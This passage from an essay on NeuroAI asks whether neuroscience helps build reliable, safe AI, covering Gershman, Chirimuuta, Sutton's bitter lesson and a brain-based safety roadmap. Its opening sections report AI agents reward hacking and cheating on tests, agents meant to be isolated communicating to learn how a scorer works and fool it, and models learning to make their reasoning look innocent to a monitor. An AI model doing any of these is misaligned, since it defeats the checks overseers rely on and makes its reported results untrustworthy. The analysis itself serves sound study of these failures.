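Someone who saw only the pass rate would think training had gone very well. Stronger feedback makes the problem worse, since doubling the effect of each round would bring the agent to the bottom row after five rounds instead of ten.

In this model, cheating spreads whenever a cheat is more likely to pass than an honest attempt. If honest attempts pass half the time, a check that catches more than half the cheats is enough to reverse the trend. On a hard task where honest attempts pass 2% of the time, the check has to catch more than 98%. If the task is impossible, no imperfect check is enough. (A penalty for getting caught would help, but it would also favour cheats that are harder to detect.)

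A second source of evidence, such as a model's reasoning, can reveal cheating that a score hides. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and detected many cases of cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). This works best if the reviewer's verdict isn't used in training. Otherwise the model may learn to produce reasoning that looks innocent even when it cheats.

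### When the parts have aims of their own

Agents can also help each other cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated had discovered a way to communicate, and that many worked together to learn how a test was scored and how to fool the scorer.

Models of noise don't account for this. In von Neumann's network, for example, a faulty gate's errors aren't aimed at gaps in the checks. Ordinary correlated errors are different too, because one model doesn't learn the mistake from another.

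Communication between agents can greatly increase the damage from a rare discovery. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw in the scoring. If the agents are isolated, on average about one of them can exploit it. There is a 70% chance that at least one agent finds the flaw, and if the agents share what they find, all 1,200 can then exploit it, which raises the average to about 840. Testing agents one at a time could measure the 0.1% but would not reveal this increase.

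Adding copies of the agent could therefore make the system less safe, because each copy is another chance to find the flaw. Voting or backups will work as intended only if the engineer prevents the copies from communicating with each other and from accessing the scoring program.

### Misdirected drives in people and animals

People also engage in reward hacking. A call-centre worker paid by the number of calls may hang up on customers with difficult problems. Chen and Macosko compare reward hacking to several ways innate drives go wrong. People evolved to seek calorie-rich food, and manufacturers now sell refined sugar that satisfies this drive but provides little nutrition. Addictive drugs act on the brain's reward system. Caribou start their migration based on day length, but the plants they eat grow according to temperature, so in a warming climate the animals arrive at the wrong time.

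These cases call for different remedies. The caribou's drive relies on a cue that used to work, so this is distribution shift rather than gaming, and the remedy would be a better cue. With sugar, other people have designed a product to exploit the drive. Drug use is closest to an agent that tampers with its tests, since the person acts directly on the signal that is supposed to guide behaviour.

Biology may therefore help with this problem, although the relevant research is more on motivation, addiction and social behaviour than on motor control. One idea comes from the steering subsystem's separate senses. If a mouse's hawk detector doesn't depend on what the cortex has learned, the mouse can't learn to stop detecting hawks. The counterpart in AI would be a check that the agent's training doesn't affect, such as a bank's own record of whether a payment arrived. But innate detectors are crude,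 and checking work such as a legal opinion would probably still require a learned model, which the agent may be able to fool.

Another possibility is to give the system several competing goals. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* argues that animals behave coherently for long periods while balancing many objectives, and that understanding how they do it will help engineers align AI with human values. The essay doesn't test that claim, and adding objectives may not be enough. Suppose a company rewards a customer-service agent for closing complaints quickly. The agent closes them without solving anything, so the company adds a penalty whenever a customer writes again. The agent can avoid the penalty by solving the problem or by blocking the customer's address. The penalty helps only if the agent can't control whose messages get through.

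## Whether neuroscience adds anything to engineering

Much of the theory in the earlier sections began in engineering. Wiener's ideas about feedback grew partly out of work on aiming guns, Black developed his while trying to build a better amplifier, and Smith designed his predictor for industrial processes decades before neuroscientists looked for one in the cerebellum. Engineering also produced redundancy and fail-safes, which make a failure harmless, as when a train's brakes engage because an air hose breaks. If neuroscientists took these ideas from engineers, an engineer who takes them back may learn nothing that isn't in a control textbook. The engineer may even be worse off, because a claim about the cerebellum is much harder to check than a claim about an amplifier.

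### Which way the ideas travelled

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) argues that ideas have mostly flowed from AI and other technical fields into neuroscience. For example, information theory already existed when biologists used it to interpret neural firing. Gershman thinks this order is hard to avoid, because recordings don't show which details of a brain matter for computation. Researchers need a theory to identify those details, so it is fair to ask what the brain contributed.

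Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision for years, are often cited as an example of AI inspired by the brain. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex of cats that each respond to light in one part of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima based a network on their findings in 1980. His network and its successors apply copies of the same small detector across the whole image, whereas the cells Hubel and Wiesel described responded to areas that ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and differed in layout, and some cells responded to only one eye.

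The assumption that a detector is identical at every position contradicted the biology but turned out to be very useful. A 5-by-5-pixel detector fits into a 28-by-28-pixel image in 576 positions. Using identical copies instead of a different detector at each position reduces the number of weights the network has to learn from 14,400 to 25.

Gershman gives a similar account of temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from reward that corrects a prediction as soon as a later prediction disagrees with it. A chess program that rates its chances at 60% before a move and 50% after the reply can lower the first estimate without waiting for the game to end. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed the method, were also studying how animals learn. They published major papers on animal learning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same data, but only the second used the method. Gershman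 reasons that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, they would have found the method by 1981. This argument is a little hasty, since people can take years to see what their data imply, and an interest in animals may have kept the two men working on the problem.

### Where the engineering idea helps biologists, and where it strains

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2016) looks at the same exchange from the biologists' side in *Crash Testing an Engineering Framework in Neuroscience*, which examines robustness, roughly the ability to keep working despite damage or disturbance. She argues that engineering concepts help neuroscientists define robustness in a testable way, form hypotheses about what produces it, and measure how much of it a system has.

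The journal version of *Crash Testing an Engineering Framework in Neuroscience* cites an example in which Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced the premotor cortex on one side of the brain in mice preparing to move. The activity that encoded the plan soon recovered, but not when they silenced both sides, so the intact side had apparently restored the other. An engineer would recognise two linked copies, and the idea of redundancy suggests which parts to disable together. Engineering also offers a way to measure robustness. A cable that breaks at 30 tonnes and normally carries 10 has a safety factor of 3, and a neuroscientist can similarly measure how much of a circuit an animal can lose before its behaviour fails.

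But Chirimuuta also argues that brains differ significantly from engineered objects, which raises doubts about how far the framework applies. She recommends treating it as an idealisation, like a frictionless surface in physics. In her later book, *The Brain Abstracted*, she extends the point to models and analogies of the brain in general, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 186 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2024). In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij raise a related objection to the popular phrase "reverse engineering the brain". They argue that reverse engineering is not a single method, and that it proceeds differently when the thing under study was engineered.

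Earlier examples show three conditions under which the idealisation comes under strain:

- *Nobody has specified the function.* A bridge is robust if it keeps carrying traffic, and its designers can say how much. Neuroscientists have to infer what a movement is for, and Berniker and colleagues' experiment with the virtual cliff showed how uncertain such inferences are. Someone who guesses the wrong function may mistake a useful adjustment for a failure.
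- *No part is simply a spare.* A boat's second engine has one job. In the crab's stomach circuit, many combinations of settings give the same rhythm, and none of the parts is a backup for another. A neuron that seems unnecessary in one task may be essential in the next.
- *The normal state keeps changing.* Losing the motor cortex ruins a rat's chances at the lever task before training but not after it, so there is no single answer to how well rats tolerate this damage.

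A trained neural network has some of the same features. Developers choose what it trains on, but they can't read its goals from its weights, and it has no parts labelled as spares. Its weights usually stay fixed after release, so the third condition applies mainly between versions. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying systems that nobody designed, and AI researchers now have to do the same, so the objection is stronger against borrowing designs from biology than against borrowing methods from neuroscience.

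### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues more broadly against building knowledge about minds into AI. He concludes from 70 years of research that general methods which use more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation try to improve their systems by adding human knowledge, which helps for a while, until a simpler method with far more computation overtakes them. Sutton adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity.

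Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, fit this argument well. Anthony Zador is a leading advocate of NeuroAI and helped propose guaranteed lower layers for robots, yet in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024) he calls transformers "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI". They look little like anything he expects to find in the brain, and he attributes their success to how well they suit current computer chips.

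Zador also admitted that he had been wrong to insist that a language model without any experience of the physical world would never be much good. For a while he could still stump language models by asking what was wrong with making shoelaces from uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 explained the problem at length. By the autumn of 2026, models built without a theory of the cerebellum were solving programming tasks that engineers had written to be hard for them, as Vrdoljak and colleagues' experiment showed.

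Zador still expects scaling to run into limits. In a lecture reported by Stony Brook University, he said that a century of better aeroplanes does not mean one will ever fly to the moon. The analogy doesn't identify the limit, though, and his experience with the spaghetti question is a reason to be cautious about predicting one.

A better reply is that Sutton's lesson is compatible with some kinds of neuroscience. It counts against programming in the contents of a mind, such as a particular way of representing space, but not against studying how brains learn or what signals they learn from. It therefore doesn't weaken Marblestone's case for studying those signals. His Asterisk essay describes DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games as perhaps the high point of optimism about the brain, because the system drew on theories of how animals replay memories and learn from reward.

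The lesson is also about performance, and Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved more slowly. Networks also remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool them. For example, a network may label a photograph of a chihuahua a microwave after changes that a person can't see. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most resistant networks on one standard set of small images took about as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, and still did worse than people. Scaling helps, but it takes so much computing that other ideas are worth trying.

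### What a working example is good for

Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind gave the classic defence of studying the brain in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They point out that the brain is the only existing proof that human-level general intelligence is possible, and that the vast range of possible designs probably contains very few that work, so it makes sense to examine the one known success. The same argument applies to reliable movement, since people who carry a full cup across a room prove that noisy, slow components can produce it.

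Such a proof shows that a goal is achievable by some means, but not that the same means will work on a computer. Its practical value is in narrowing the search for a design. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 possible designs work and a team can test 20. Testing at random gives the team an 18% chance of finding one that works. If biology narrows the search to 100 designs, 5 of which work, the chance rises to 68%. If only one of the 100 works, the chance is 20%, barely better than testing at random, and if none do, all 20 tests will fail. The defence therefore depends on whether designs that evolved for bodies are unusually likely to work in software, which has to be shown case by case.

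Gershman suggests a more modest use for neuroscience. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, the match is a clue that the method is on the right track. This could help researchers choose between methods that score equally well on existing tests, although he stresses that a match is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to be good.

Engineers may also learn from brains and bodies how to combine parts they already have. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, Burden (2024) describes a review in which he and four colleagues compared animals and robots on power, frame, motors or muscles, sensors, and control. The engineered parts were mostly as good as the biological ones or better. For example, a good lithium-ion battery can deliver 10 kilowatts per kilogram, about ten times as much as animal tissue (CU Boulder, *Robots can't outrun animals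 (yet). A new study explores why*, 2024). Yet animals ran better, and the team concluded that the animals' advantage lay in how their parts work together. A leg muscle, for instance, moves the limb, makes its own power from fats and sugars, and contains nerves that sense pressure.

Robots have since closed part of the gap. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that only six of the 21 robots finished the 2025 race in Beijing, and that a year later a robot beat the human world record. In August 2026 another robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has (ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026). But roboticists consider sprinting the easy part of the problem (Popa, *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, 2026). A track is flat and predictable. In 2024 CU Boulder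 compared a cockroach, which runs over gravel and up walls, with a tiny robot that was fast in a straight line but poor on bumpy ground.

Burden and his colleagues reached their conclusion largely by elimination, so it helps engineers decide where to look more than what to build. Burden admits that engineers have no good measure of how well parts work together, and thinks they would make faster progress with one. He also describes a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures, yet can still fly and find hosts with the fewer than 400 that remain. The wasp is evidence that good control can take very little computing, but it doesn't show engineers how to achieve that.

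### A roadmap from the brain to safer AI

Mineault and colleagues' roadmap is the fullest attempt to turn this defence into a research programme. It assesses eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer, from detailed simulations of neurons to tools for examining artificial networks. Mineault and colleagues want to find out which human properties are worth having and reproduce only those, since people are also biased and start wars.

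The proposal closest to motor control is to build embodied digital twins, which are computer models of whole animals. Researchers would record an animal's neural activity and behaviour and train a network to predict what comes next. They would then connect the network to a simulated body with simulated senses and train it further in a virtual world. The body matters because an animal's movements change what it senses next, and a model trained only on recordings cannot produce those changes.

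Parts of this already exist. In one project that the roadmap describes, Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to make a realistic virtual rat imitate the movements of real rats. The network's internal activity resembled activity in the brain areas that control movement in real rats. This is the kind of match Gershman recommends looking for, but it doesn't show that the virtual rat moves more reliably than one with an ordinary controller.

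Such a model is difficult to judge because small errors grow, so even a good twin will soon stop doing exactly what its original does, much as a weather forecast fails after a couple of weeks. Mineault and colleagues suggest testing long-term behaviour as one would test a climate model, by checking whether it is typical. In the "embodied Turing test", a virtual animal passes if observers can't distinguish it from a real one. This is an odd target for anyone interested in dependable machines, since a virtual rat would have to make a real rat's mistakes to pass.

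The safety case for copying brains and bodies rests on the idea that only a small share of possible intelligent systems behave in ways compatible with human life, and that copying would steer developers towards that share. Mineault and colleagues say this premise needs careful examination. The data may also come too slowly. They estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles every 5.2 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, computing power would grow by a factor of about 75 to 1,350 in the time it takes the number of recorded neurons to double.

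### Borrowing robustness from vision

The roadmap's best evidence on whether reliability transfers comes from vision, not movement. People are not fooled by the altered chihuahua, so a network that represents images as a brain does might resist such attacks too. Several teams have trained image classifiers partly to match brain recordings from mice or monkeys, and report accuracy gains of about 9% to 37% on altered or noisy images. One of the largest gains came from a network whose first stage imitated monkey visual cortex, based on recordings from only 102 neurons.

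As far as Mineault and colleagues know, nobody has run the direct test, which would be to train a large network simply to imitate neural activity and then attack it. They ran a simulation instead, with a robust artificial network as a stand-in for the brain. First they trained this "teacher" on adversarial examples until it resisted them. Then they trained "student" networks on a set of simple artificial patterns. Some students learned only the right labels. Others also had to match the teacher's representations, so that whenever the teacher responded similarly to two patterns, the student had to do so as well. A further group learned from adversarial examples directly, which is the standard engineering defence. With the smallest training set, the results under attack were:

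| How the student learned | Accuracy under attack | Compared with no protection | Compared with the standard defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% | – | −23 points |
| Labels and the teacher's representations | 62% | +17 points | −6 points |
| Adversarial examples | 68% | +23 points | – |

Combining both methods improved on the standard defence by at most about one percentage point, a gain developers could also get by roughly doubling the computing power.

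The simulation favoured the case for using brain data in several ways. The researchers could take unlimited, noise-free data from the teacher. Real neurons are noisy, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with small photographs and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. The teacher had also learned its robustness from adversarial examples, so the experiment shows that one network can pass robustness to another, but not whether the brain has a kind worth transferring. Mineault and colleagues conclude that transferring robustness directly from the brain has limited scope, but hope that understanding the brain's methods will inspire better defences. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, by one of the roadmap's authors, acknowledges that nobody yet knows why people resist these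 attacks.

### Choosing the comparison

Matching the brain-like teacher worked clearly better than having no protection (third column of the table), but an engineer who already used the standard defence would lose 6 points by switching (fourth column). According to the roadmap, most published studies of brain data report only the comparison with unprotected networks.

Comparing a method with an unprotected model can show that the method has some effect, but many other methods, including crude ones, also have some effect. It is more useful to measure how much a biological method improves on the best alternative with the same resources. The method should also be tested in combination with the standard defence, because it may still add protection even if it performs worse on its own. In the simulation, matching representations did improve the standard defence slightly, which is the simulation's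 most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to use neural data.

### A test for borrowed ideas

These cases suggest what anyone who claims to have improved an AI system with an idea from the body should supply.

A claim that neuroscience improved an engineering design needs to name a mechanism specific enough to switch off. "Inspired by the cerebellum" is too vague, but a design could be tested with and without "fast weights that fade and slow weights that do not." Removing that mechanism from Jayasinghe and colleagues' fault-recovery robots made almost no difference, so the robots' success was not evidence that the mechanism helped.

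It also needs a prediction that an engineer who knew nothing about brains would not have made. Otherwise a good result only confirms standard engineering knowledge. Finally, it needs a matched comparison, in which the rival system has the same information, computing power and amount of tuning. NeuroVLA's comparison was not matched, because its rivals lacked its fast force measurements.

The small fish from the section on feedback, which adjust their speed by a percentage, are a useful test case. Suppose an agent controls the number of copies of a web program in the same way. Twenty copies are running at 75% of capacity and the target is 50%, so the agent multiplies 20 by 75/50 and runs 30. Later the company moves to computers twice as fast, and 10 copies are running at 75%. The percentage rule correctly gives 15, while a rule that always added ten copies for the same excess would give 20.

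The mechanism is clear and the prediction is correct, but the idea fails the test because Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many computers, already uses this ratio to decide how many copies of a program to run. The fish also respond less strongly per unit of drift when the drift is large. That might still be worth testing, but Kubernetes can limit how quickly the number of copies changes, so a fair comparison would need that limit switched on and well tuned.

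An idea that fails the test can still be useful, and a company with a good percentage rule has no reason to care whether it came from studying fish. The test matters to someone deciding whether to fund more research on fish, or whether to trust a product because its design resembles a nervous system.

Passing this test takes a lot of data, because agents' results vary widely from run to run. Suppose the best existing harness succeeds on 60% of attempts and a new one, based on the spinal cord, succeeds on 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 1,470 independent attempts with each harness.
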